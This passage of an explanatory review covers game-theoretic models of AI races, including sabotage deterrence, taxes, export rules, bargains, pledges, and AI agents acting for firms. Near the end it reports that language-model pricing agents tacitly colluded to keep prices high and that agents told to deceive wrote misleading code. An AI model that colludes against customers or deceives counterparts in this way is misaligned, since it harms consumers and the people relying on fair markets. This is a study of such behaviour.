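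Patell and Guest think the task is easier in practice because adversaries aren't certain that they face a decisive advantage. In the example with a total advantage, a government that puts the danger at 22% will attack and one that puts it at 16% won't, so a partly believable promise could be enough. The promise might also need to last only until the other side expects to catch up. They contrast this with Hendrycks and Khoja, who wrote in 2025 that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them" but didn't consider how a state might build such trust.

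### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

States that can't trust each other's promises may use threats instead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A state that made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded, so no state would make the bid. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can strike first without suffering devastating retaliation.

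The timing differs from nuclear deterrence for a reason that *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* makes precise. In a nuclear standoff, a state that waits survives, so it gains by striking first only if the prize exceeds

(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*,

where *π* is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *I* is the cost of acting and *D* is the loss from retaliation. With *I* = 7 and *D* = 100, as before, the prize must exceed about 53 if the strike has a 70% chance of working, and 970 if it has a 10% chance. A larger *D* raises the bar further. In the same paper's AGI race, nobody can retaliate against the winner, so under MAIM the rival has to act while it still can.

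For the threat to work, the rival must be able to notice the bid, be able to stop it, and be willing to try. Let *m* be the probability that all of this happens. If a successful bid gains a state *G* and a wrecked one loses it *C*, the bid is worth (1 − *m*)*G* − *mC*. The threat deters it when

*m* > *G*/(*G* + *C*).

If success is worth 10 and a wrecked project means a loss of 2, *m* has to exceed 83% to deter the state. Suppose the rival is 90% likely to notice, 90% likely to act if it notices, and 90% likely to succeed if it acts. Then *m* is only 73%, and the state goes ahead. Nuclear deterrence can work with much less certainty because the punishment is much worse. If *C* were 40, any chance above 20% would be enough. A rival could threaten wider retaliation to raise *C*, but that threat would be harder to believe.

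The rival also has to prefer sabotage to doing nothing. Let *b* be the probability it gives to the project bringing dominance, *σ* the chance that sabotage works, *L* the loss from a rival's dominance, *k* the direct cost of sabotage, *ε* the chance that it leads to war, and *W* the loss from that war. Sabotage is worthwhile when

*bσL* > *k* + *εW*.

Suppose being dominated by a rival and going to war would each be a loss of 100, while sabotage has an 80% chance of preventing dominance and attempting it is a loss of 1. A government certain that it would otherwise be dominated would accept up to a 79% risk that sabotage leads to war. One that puts the chance of dominance at 10% would accept only 7%. The threat of sabotage is therefore believable mainly from governments that already take superintelligence seriously. Disbelief makes preventive war unlikely, but it also weakens this threat.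 *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) similarly argues that MAIM can work only if the main governments believe in it.

A threat also needs an assurance that the rival won't carry it out against a state that holds back. If a state that held back still had a 50% chance of losing 2 to sabotage, the value of *m* needed for deterrence in the example would rise from 83% to 92%. In Root's model, restraint doesn't protect a state, because sabotage is the dominant strategy and part of ordinary competition. MAIM, by contrast, depends on a threat that states rarely carry out.

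### Red lines, hardened projects and false alarms

Formal models of MAIM itself are scarce, and most of the criticism concerns whether real governments could meet its conditions. RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr responded within days of the proposal's publication in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a later work by one of the three, objects that the red lines are unclear and that fear and misperception could leave both sides ready to attack with little provocation.

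AI development has no obvious equivalent of a missile launch. Suppose a project advances in 100 steps, each adding one percentage point to the chance of dominance. In the example above, stopping one step would gain the rival 0.8 but lose it 1, even with no risk of war, so a rival that judged each step separately would never act. To stop the project, it would have to treat some early step as proof that the rest would follow, and the other side would have to know which step that was.

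Hendrycks and colleagues answer that states should make their readiness to act common knowledge and distinguish destabilizing projects from acceptable uses of AI. They think states can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections instead of relying only on spies. Inspections would help, but they would have to keep up with the technology. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call AI a moving target because better chips and algorithms keep changing what a project of a given size can do.

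States can also protect or hide their projects. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, find that deterrence by sabotage is stable only if rivals can see each other's projects and interfere with them. Security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough to let in a rival state. Barnett and Scher think rivals can probably see and interfere with today's projects, which need many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that progress beyond the current frontier will eventually not require large data centers, so they think deterrence by sabotage could delay dangerous AI but not prevent it permanently.

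Hendrycks and colleagues don't want states to harden their projects against attack, since the deterrent works only while each side stays vulnerable. But each state would prefer to protect its own project while its rival's stays exposed, so maintaining mutual vulnerability is a kind of prisoner's dilemma. A rival could treat hardening as a hostile act and respond to it, but the states would then have to agree on another red line.

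RAND's work on preventive attack gives the opposite advice. As Clark reports, it recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centers so that an attack would achieve less. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly argues for making the American AI ecosystem more resilient, whether or not the United States wins the race. The disagreement is largely about whether the greater danger is an attack on an AI project or what the project might produce. Hardening limits the damage from an attack, but it also removes a way to stop a dangerous project.

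Escalation is the most serious objection. Suppose that only 5% of suspicious projects are real bids for dominance, and that a state's intelligence services flag 90% of the real bids and 10% of the harmless projects. A flagged project then has only about a 32% chance of being a real bid. With the earlier numbers, a government would still gain by sabotaging it as long as the risk of war was below about 25%, so a government could act rationally even though about two thirds of its targets were harmless.

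Hendrycks and colleagues treat military attack as a last resort. They want rivals to understand in advance how each side would escalate, so that neither mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war, and they suggest building data centers far from cities. These measures would reduce the harm from a mistake more than the chance of one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that better security could make covert sabotage impossible, leaving overt attack as the only threat. A state that wrongly believed its rival was secretly training a dangerous system might then fire missiles at a data center and risk nuclear war. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high under both deterrence by sabotage and a US national project to win the AI race. But they rate the risk of losing control of AI as lower under deterrence, because development would be slower.

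### Racing, deterrence and cooperation compared

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compare these strategies by starting from the case for racing and changing its payoffs one step at a time. In the table, as in the earlier games, T is the payoff for racing alone, R for mutual restraint, P for mutual racing and S for restraint while the other side races.

| Step in the argument | T | R | P | S | Game |
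|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Count the dangers of a race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Doubt that winning brings dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | On the boundary |
| Count the benefits of cooperation | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Stag hunt |

The dangers in the second row include loss of control, misuse of AI by whoever controls it, and preventive war. A race also leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability. It makes that research less useful too, because a state that won't slow down gains little from learning that its system is unsafe.

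The third row reflects doubts about how far ahead a winner would get. A small lead might not bring dominance, and a large one would be hard to keep while rivals could steal the leader's models or sabotage its projects. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say racing is no longer a dominant strategy here. But with these payoffs, racing is still as good as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races, so even the slightest distrust of the rival would give a state reason to race.

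The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the last step, which raises the payoff from mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation could reduce many of the dangers without adding to the risk of war. If these numbers measured real values, a state would need to be only one third sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend them only as rankings. The increase also assumes that cooperation would succeed, which is much of what advocates of racing dispute. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that cooperation would need ways to verify compliance and strong penalties for cheating, and that few concrete proposals for such penalties exist.

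Deterrence can help produce the same stag hunt by lowering T, since a state that races alone might lose its project. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether states should pursue deterrence, and they can't determine whether it or a race carries the greater risk of nuclear war. Deterrence could slow development and leave more time for safety research, but a state trying to police a powerful adversary would also want AI systems that are good at gaining and using power, which might be harder to control.

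They see cooperation as the more robust choice and suggest that deterrence might allow time to arrange it. The threat of sabotage may give governments a reason to negotiate, but actual sabotage, especially of a harmless project, could destroy the trust that an agreement would need.

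## Which taxes, bargains and rules would change the incentives?

A threat of sabotage discourages racing by reducing its expected payoff. Economists developed milder ways to discourage ordinary externalities such as pollution. Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920 that governments charge people for the harm they do to others, and Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the victims could instead pay them to stop. Both remedies work in the first example of two AI firms, where speeding up gains a firm 10 but causes an expected harm of 6 to itself and 6 to its rival.

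### Charges, payments and lawsuits

Suppose a regulator charges each firm 6 for speeding up. A firm that speeds up alone then gets 10 − 6 − 6 = −2, instead of the 4 it would get without the charge, and restraint is its dominant strategy. Any charge above 4 would be enough, but a regulator that sets the charge equal to the harm to the rival doesn't need to know what the firm would gain. A firm with a gain of 15 would pay the 6 and speed up anyway, which is the right result for the two firms together because the gain exceeds the total harm of 12.

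Without a regulator, the rival could pay the firm to hold back. The firm gives up 4 by holding back and the rival avoids a harm of 6, so any payment between 4 and 6 leaves both better off. When both firms are able to speed up, each has to pay the other, and equal payments cancel out. They are left with a contract for mutual restraint, which they need a court to enforce because either firm would gain 4 by breaking it.

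Rival states have no common tax office or court. Each government can charge its own firms, but if the two firms are in different countries, a government that stops its own firm leaves its country with −6 instead of −2 unless the other government also stops its firm. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, note that governments may therefore regulate too little in order to outcompete each other. Payments between states are also hard to enforce. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, point out that a state that has received a lump sum can go back to racing, while a leader that pays in installments can stop once its rival is too far behind to matter.

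Liability is a charge that a firm pays only if the harm occurs. Suppose the expected harm of 6 is a 1% chance of losing 600. A firm that had to compensate its rival in full would face an expected bill of 6, the same as Pigou's charge. But the firm would also lose 600 itself in the disaster, so it might not be able to pay in full. If it had only 100 left, its expected bill would be 1, and it would still gain 3 after the bill by speeding up alone. Liability would deter it only if it expected to have more than 400 left. If the disaster destroyed the firm or the courts, the firm would pay nothing.

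Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, raise another doubt about charges that fall due after a disaster. By then, every firm that can stop using the technology has already stopped, so charging them no longer changes anyone's choice and a government may not bother. But Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that in many scenarios liability works better than restrictions set in advance. A court can use what people have learned since a product came out, which a regulator acting beforehand has to guess. That is a good argument for liability when accidents are survivable and firms can pay for them, but it doesn't help with the disasters in these models.

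Even a perfect charge for danger would not end the competition for the prize. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the chance of disaster would still be 33% with such a charge, compared with 6% under the common rule.

### How much risk is worth taking?

To set a charge or a common rule, someone has to decide how much danger the benefits of AI justify. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks what a planner who counted everyone's welfare equally would do. In the model, using AI makes consumption grow at a rate *g* but brings a yearly probability *δ* of human extinction. Let *v* be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The planner keeps using AI until

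*v* = *g*/*δ*.

Below that point, another year of growth is worth more than the lives it puts at risk. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so *v* is now about 6. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less, so *v* rises. How fast it rises depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With growth of 10% and a yearly risk of 1%, AI is worth using until *v* reaches 10.

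| *γ* | Years of AI-driven growth | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2%, *g*/*δ* is only 5, and the planner wouldn't use AI at all. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration, but they show that the planner's decision can depend on a difference in risk that nobody knows how to measure.

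Jones also considers a single gamble taken when AI arrives. If AI raises growth from 2% to 10%, the planner accepts a risk of at most 4.9% when *γ* is 2 and 1.9% when it is 3. Even infinite consumption would raise these limits only to 7.1% and 2.6%. But if AI also halved death rates, the limits with 10% growth would be 29% and 26.5%, because longer lives directly offset the risk of death.

States could disagree about a common rule even if they agreed on the danger. With *γ* at 2, *v* is about 2.5 for people who consume half as much as the average American. At a yearly risk of 2%, those people would want to use AI, but the average American would not.

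Acemoglu and Lensman add a reason to wait, which is that people can learn whether the technology is dangerous. In their model AI may or may not lead to a disaster, and each year without one makes it less likely that one will ever come. If a disaster does strike, some sectors of the economy can't return to the old technology. Suppose a sector produces *x* a year with the old technology and *y* with AI, and AI would do damage *D* a year after a disaster. The sector should adopt AI when

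*y* − *x* > *μλη* × [*x*/(*ρ* − *g*₀) + (*D* − *y*)/(*ρ* − *g*₁)].

The left side is the extra output now. On the right, *μ* is the current probability that AI is the dangerous kind, *λ* is the yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive if it is, and *η* is the chance that the sector gets stuck. The bracket is the lasting loss if the sector gets stuck, where *ρ* is the discount rate and *g*₀ and *g*₁ are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

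In the example, *μ* starts at 20%, a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive, half of the adopters would get stuck, and the yearly damage is one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows at 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. The condition then gives the following waits.

| Growth with AI | First sectors adopt | Half have adopted | All have adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
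| 2.6% | 18 years | 35 years | 43 years |
| 3.8% | 9 years | 48 years | 59 years |

Faster growth makes AI attractive sooner in the safest sectors, but it delays adoption in the others because the damage grows with the technology's power.

Firms that count only part of the damage adopt AI too early. The tax that corrects this is *μλη* × *U*/(*ρ* − *g*₁), where *U* is the yearly damage they leave out. If *U* equals a sector's output, the tax starts at 36% of that output when AI grows at 2.6%, and at 250% when it grows at 3.8%. The higher tax amounts to a ban, and a regulator would have to choose between the two rates based on a growth forecast. The right tax also differs by sector. A uniform tax can't stop a harmful use from spreading early if it is very profitable, as disinformation might be for a social media company. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest barring AI from the most dangerous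 sectors until a set date, and they prove that some rule of this kind always improves on having none.

### When cheaper computing power adds danger

Governments can also influence a race through the price of computing power. In Jensen and colleagues' model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of the total performance. If it spends *X* on performance and *Y* on safety, then

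performance *P* = *BX*^*β*, and safety *S* = *AY*^*α*/*P*^*θ*.

*S* is the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster, so an *S* of 9 means a 90% chance of safety. The number *θ* measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves. A developer that doubles both kinds of spending multiplies *S* by 2 to the power *α* − *θβ*. Cheaper computing power therefore makes a race between equals more dangerous if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*, and safer if *θ* is smaller.

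Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5, so the dividing line is 1. Two equal firms face a 10% risk of a disaster that would harm each firm as much as winning would benefit it. By the model's equations, cutting the price by three quarters raises the risk to 12% if *θ* is 2 and lowers it to 8% if *θ* is 0.5. Nobody knows *θ* for advanced AI. Many studies have measured how performance grows with computing power, but Jensen and colleagues could cite only a few that did the same for safety.

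A government could also offer one developer a discount on computing power. If the discount is large enough, the chance of disaster falls almost to zero, because the other developers can no longer compete and the favored one can spend its cheap computing power on safety. It might not spend it that way if it valued better performance for its own sake. A smaller discount can make the race more dangerous than no discount.

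Helping the more careful developer can backfire too. If two developers differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, it is often safer to subsidize the *less* worried one. Once ahead, it feels less pressure to cut corners, and its worried rival won't give up much safety to catch up. Subsidizing the worried developer puts more pressure on the other to cut corners. Jensen and colleagues find a clear case for helping the cautious side only when its rival thinks safety is very easy to achieve and only the winner can cause a disaster. They tested these claims by solving the model for many sets of parameter values, so exceptions may exist.

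### A rule that raises a rival's costs

The United States now restricts computing power for some competitors and not for others. Chinese companies could not legally buy the most advanced American chips, but they could rent them in Southeast Asian data centers, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. The Commerce Department released a rule on November 16, 2026, that aims to stop this. Under the rule, suppliers need a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). TechCrunch estimates that the limit equals the power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports.

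A rule that raises only one firm's costs differs from Pigou's charge because it depends on who owns a project, not on how dangerous the project is. In the two-firm example, suppose the rule raises B's cost of speeding up by 5. B's gain from speeding up drops to 5, which is less than the expected harm to itself, so B holds back whatever A does. A still speeds up and gets 4, while B gets −6. The danger is lower than in a mutual race, but the rule gives A no new reason to consider the harm it does to B.

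The effect of such a rule on safety in a real race depends partly on how far behind it leaves the follower. A leader with a large margin can be careful, but a very hostile follower may start to gamble, as in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a wider gap can also lead the weaker side to cut corners on safety when *θ* is low. This matters most if a losing project can cause a disaster. A government that expected to lose power quickly and permanently because of the rule would have more reason to consider sabotage or attack.

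The rule may not last in its present form. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), notes that the department had previously advised that its export regulations did not cover providing computing power, and had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. Policy has also both tightened and loosened within a year. In January the department began to consider licenses for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). If Chinese companies expect the limits to change again, the rule may have less effect on their long-term plans.

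### Technology in return for restraint

A leader could also offer to relax such controls as part of a bargain. Stafford and Trager model a deal in which the leader shares some of its technology and the follower gives up the race for a decisive breakthrough. They name it after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they aren't building weapons.

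In the model, every discovery brings immediate benefits and might be the breakthrough. Research costs money and sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states. Under the deal, only the leader does research, and each time it makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one. The gap between the two states stays the same, the follower saves the cost of research, and there are fewer accidents. If either state cheats, they go back to racing.

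In one example, the deal works only when the follower is exactly two discoveries behind. A follower that is one behind has too good a chance of winning to give up, and a leader that is three or more ahead expects to win anyway and won't share. A chip rule that widened the gap from two discoveries to three would therefore end the bargain in this example. Deals are limited to a middle range of gaps like this when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that a follower would keep racing however far behind it was. If discoveries are worth less, a distant follower either accepts a deal or drops out without one, and if they are worth too much, no gap makes a deal possible.

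Higher stakes can make this bargain easier. In the example, losing the race lowers a state's payoff by 4 in every later period. If the reduction were only 1, the leader would refuse to share whatever the size of the gap, because it would have less to fear from a race.

Sharing technology with the follower can keep it from racing when cash payments can't. If the leader pays cash and keeps its discoveries, the gap widens until the follower is no longer a threat and the payments stop. A follower that foresees this will start racing before then, and a leader that foresees that will stop paying even sooner, so the deal never begins. Shared technology keeps the follower close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a reason to keep sharing. Stafford and Trager find that cash deals unravel mainly when discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is far off; in other cases, only cash works.

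The deal can also hold despite some secrecy. For some parameter values, a follower that could do research secretly would still choose not to, because research is expensive and an accident might reveal it. If the follower can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can promise to share one on each scheduled date. But a run of bad luck may leave the leader with nothing new to share, and the follower can't tell whether the leader was unlucky or cheated.

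The paper's historical case is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the first drafts, which only banned the spread of weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons objected, including some that could soon have built them, and the final treaty promised these countries help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

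It is uncertain how much the bargain contributed to this. American security guarantees also discouraged some countries from pursuing nuclear weapons. The historian Swango denies that the United States committed itself to providing assistance when it ratified the treaty. Some studies find that countries that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to pursue weapons, although one of them also finds that joining the treaty makes a weapons program less likely. The same problem could be worse with AI, because a model that helps run a factory may also speed up research on the next model.

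The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a somewhat similar exchange. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, but everyone would keep access to current, safe applications. Unlike in Stafford and Trager's deal, the leader would have to stop too.

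### Promising to give away the winnings

Firms would also have less reason to race if the winner had promised to give away much of the prize. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, a pledge by AI firms to donate a large share of any extraordinary profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this pledge to Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which firms skimp on safety to win.

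Let *t* be the share that firms pledge and *w* how bad a firm thinks it is for the money to go to charity, on the same scale as enmity. At *w* = 0 a donation is as good as keeping the money, and at *w* = 1 it is as bad as a disaster. The pledge affects safety exactly as if enmity had fallen from *e* to

*e*(1 − *t*)/(1 − *tw*).

It also multiplies the value of every outcome by 1 − *tw*, because some of the prize now goes to causes the firms may care about less. The results below are for two firms with public capabilities, *μ* = 2 and *e* = 0.5.

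| Share pledged | Risk if *w* = 0.2 | Each firm's expected payoff | Risk if *w* = 0.5 | Each firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 0.58 | 23% | 0.58 |
| Half | 13% | 0.67 | 16% | 0.53 |
| All | 0% | 0.80 | 0% | 0.50 |

Firms that value the causes enough do best by pledging everything. The limit for a full pledge is a *w* of about 0.42 with two firms and 0.67 with five, so firms have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous. The pledge would take effect only if every firm signed, so that none could leave the sacrifice to the others.

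A full pledge looks this good partly because the model takes each firm's capability as given. Real firms have to raise billions of dollars to build theirs, and few investors would fund that work if the winner had to give the prize away. Bova and colleagues reply that firms may consider such profits very unlikely and so feel they are giving up little. Investors who put money into AI because they expect enormous profits would probably disagree.

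The leader may also want to withdraw from the pledge once it knows it is ahead. With *w* = 0.2 and a full pledge, its payoff is 0.8, but a leader ahead by more than 0.4 would do better without the pledge because its margin already allows it to be careful. By the paper's formulas, the lead is that large 64% of the time. Bova and colleagues nevertheless conclude that firms would rarely want to withdraw, mainly because they average over leads of every size. They also acknowledge O'Keefe and colleagues' worry that a winner could become powerful enough to obstruct the courts meant to enforce its promise.

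### Protection for whoever is ahead

In some of these models, safety rules protect established firms, as critics of regulation often suspect, and that protection reduces the danger. Jensen and colleagues' large discount works because no other firm can compete with the one that receives it, and Stafford and Trager's deal guarantees that the leader reaches the breakthrough first. Neither model includes what the leader might later do with its position. Charging every developer for the danger it creates would be fairer in principle, but somebody would have to measure that danger, and a large company can afford the necessary tests and lawyers more easily than a small one.

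During the negotiations over the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons, including allies of the superpowers, complained that the drafts permanently divided the world into haves and have-nots. They signed after winning access to civilian technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would eventually disarm. The American chip rule offers Chinese companies nothing comparable, so it works only as long as the United States can enforce it. A bargain is more likely to last if the follower gets something it values and the leader still has a reason to provide it after pulling further ahead.

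## What changes when AI systems choose the moves?

Taxes, treaties and pledges change what a firm or government has reason to do. But if a firm or government lets an AI system make its decisions, its rivals will respond to the system's behavior. That behavior may differ from what the owner would have chosen, sometimes because the owner wants it to.

### An agent with different goals

In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd (1987) showed that an owner who cares only about profit can earn more by rewarding a human manager for something other than profit. This is strategic delegation, which means giving an agent goals different from one's own because of how rivals will respond.

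Suppose two firms sell the same product, and each chooses how much to make. The price is 60 minus their combined output, and each unit costs 30. If both managers maximize profit, each makes 10 units, the price is 40 and each firm earns 100. Now suppose one owner bases its manager's pay 80% on profit and 20% on sales revenue. This manager acts as if a unit cost only 24, and makes 14 units. The rival's manager knows this and cuts output to 8. The price falls to 38, so the first firm earns 112 and its rival 64.

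The gain comes entirely from the rival cutting its output. If the rival had kept making 10 units, the manager with the sales bonus would have made 13 and earned only 91. But the other owner can offer a sales bonus too. The table lists A's profit first.

| | B rewards profit only | B also rewards sales |
|---|---|---|
| **A rewards profit only** | 100, 100 | 64, 112 |
| **A also rewards sales** | 112, 64 | 72, 72 |

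The owners are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both make their managers more aggressive, and both end up with 72, although customers benefit from a lower price.

When firms compete on price, owners want less aggressive managers, because a rival that expects a high price will raise its own. Suppose each firm sells 63 − 2*p* + *p*′ units, where *p* is its own price and *p*′ its rival's, and a unit again costs 30. Managers who maximize profit charge 41, and each firm earns 242. By Fershtman and Judd's method, each owner would slightly penalize its manager for sales, which would raise the price to 42 and each firm's profit to 252, this time at the customers' expense. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, reached the same pair of results. So whether owners would want more or less aggressive AI agents depends on whether a rival responds to aggression by backing down or by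 becoming more aggressive itself.

In either case the rival has to know the agent's real goals. In the first example, an owner could announce the sales bonus and secretly cancel it. If the rival believed the announcement and made 8 units, a manager who maximized profit would make 11 and earn the firm 121, more than the 112 it earns when the bonus is real. A rival that can't check has little reason to believe the announcement. It has just as little reason to believe an announcement about the goals of an AI agent whose owner can rewrite its instructions in seconds.

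An agent is more convincing, and more dangerous, if its owner really can't recall it. In the earlier game of chicken, a firm whose agent always races gets 4 if the rival sees this and yields. If both firms install such agents at the same time, each gets −7. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments suggesting that automation can make nuclear threats more credible because it reduces human control.

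### Programs that read each other

Players can also use software to commit to restraint. In 2004 the computer scientist Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's code before choosing a move. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither player would gain by replacing only their own.

In the first prisoner's dilemma between two AI firms, racing alone yields 4, mutual restraint 0, mutual racing −2 and restraint against a racer −6. Each firm can submit a program that holds back if the other program is an exact copy of itself, and otherwise races. If both do, the programs match and both firms get 0. A firm that submitted anything else would face a racing rival and get −2 at best. Both firms therefore show restraint in a game they play only once, without a court or any threat of later punishment.

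Exact matching is fragile because adding a meaningless comment to one program would make the other race (*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, 2016). *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) instead uses programs that hold back only if they find a proof that their rival will hold back against them, so a rival that races can't exploit them.

Two such programs can both hold back, even though each first needs proof that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which states that if a formal system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can also prove X. Let X be "both programs hold back". If X had a proof, both programs would find it and hold back, which would make X true. The system can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove X. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source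 Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that searches only for proofs up to a certain length, which still works if the limit is high enough.

A program could instead simulate its rival, but if the rival also simulates it, the simulations could go on forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that occasionally holds back without running a simulation, and otherwise copies what its rival does in the simulation. If it skips the simulation 5% of the time, the chain of simulations averages 20 steps. A rival that always races then gets 0.05 × 4 − 0.95 × 2 = −1.7, which is worse than the 0 from restraint.

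Real AI agents are harder to read, because a language model consists of billions of numbers and nobody can prove much about how it will behave. Duclaux and colleagues therefore also study programs that get only partial information about each other. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium and made simulated populations of programs more likely to end up cooperating.

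Language models could also write simple programs that act for them. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked models to read 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predict whether each would keep cooperating with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right up to 88% of the time. In the example, reciprocating restraint would remain the better choice as long as each firm misread the other less than 25% of the time. If each misread the other 12% of the time, two firms that reciprocated would each get −0.24 on average, while a firm that always raced would get −1.28.

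A dishonest firm would try to write code that rivals misread. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to deceive when it helped. These agents wrote programs with feints but did not score much better than their opponents. Outside a laboratory, each firm would also need proof that the code it had read was the code its rival was running.

### Quicker answers and quicker mistakes

*Institutional AI* (2026) notes that automated pricing lets sellers monitor and retaliate against each other at machine speed. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, quicker detection can support restraint. Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) tests pricing agents in a simulated market with four firms. Each firm earns 0.20 per period if all charge the monopoly price and 0.08 if all compete, while a firm that undercuts the others earns 0.34. Suppose that rivals answer any price cut by competing forever, and that a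 firm values each period's profit at 90% of the previous one's. Undercutting is then more profitable than keeping the monopoly price if rivals take six periods to respond, but not if they take five.

Fast agents leave people less time to catch an error. Suppose each exchange between two agents has a 1-in-1,000 chance of starting a mistaken round of retaliation, and a person checks on them once an hour. The chance that retaliation starts before the next check is about 6% at one exchange a minute and 97% at one exchange a second. Owners could let agents de-escalate automatically and require a person to approve any escalation, but a cheater could exploit the wait for approval.

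### Language models that set prices

The best evidence on AI agents in competition comes from pricing. In 2020 Calvano and colleagues reported that simple learning algorithms in a simulated two-firm market learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. As Lee recounts, the algorithms punished price cuts and then returned to high prices. Other researchers argued that such results could arise because the algorithms had not explored enough alternatives. In real markets, profit margins at German gas stations rose after both stations in a local two-firm market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

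Language models can keep prices high without long training in the market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. They told each agent to maximize long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. Prices rose well above the competitive level. Prices were lower when the instructions added that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, although the agents already had this information. When the researchers reset some runs and replaced an agent's notes with a plan to avoid a price war, the agent charged more. An updated August 2026 version of the paper reports similar results with GPT-5.2.

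Real competitors may use different models. Lee tested cheap models from four companies in markets with four sellers, measuring how far profits rose from the competitive level toward a monopoly's. When all four sellers used the same model, profits rose 79% of the way with Claude, 72% with Gemini and 24% with DeepSeek. The GPT sellers gained nothing, because they pushed prices above the level a monopolist would choose and lost customers. Mixing models didn't reliably restore competition. Gemini tended to pull prices up, but its rivals charged a few cents less and earned more. A firm using Gemini would have been better off with a less accommodating agent, as long as the other sellers kept prices high.

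How a firm sets up its agent matters as much as which model it uses. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a harsher market in which the cheaper of two sellers gets every customer. Of 28 pairings of standard learning algorithms, 25 ended near the competitive price. Language models that saw both firms' past prices and set a new price every period kept prices high. Models that saw only summaries of their own profits and updated their pricing every 25 periods moved toward the competitive price. Because these models also had less information, the comparison can't isolate the effect of updating less often.

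Pricing agents that keep prices high exercise mutual restraint, and the same tendency might help rivals slow an AI race without a treaty. But sellers see each other's prices immediately and can try again hundreds of times, whereas AI developers can hide their models and might not survive a mistake. Developers may also differ in how much they value the future. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) shows that when pricing agents differ in this way, the less patient one has more reason to undercut the other.

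### Language models in dilemmas and crises

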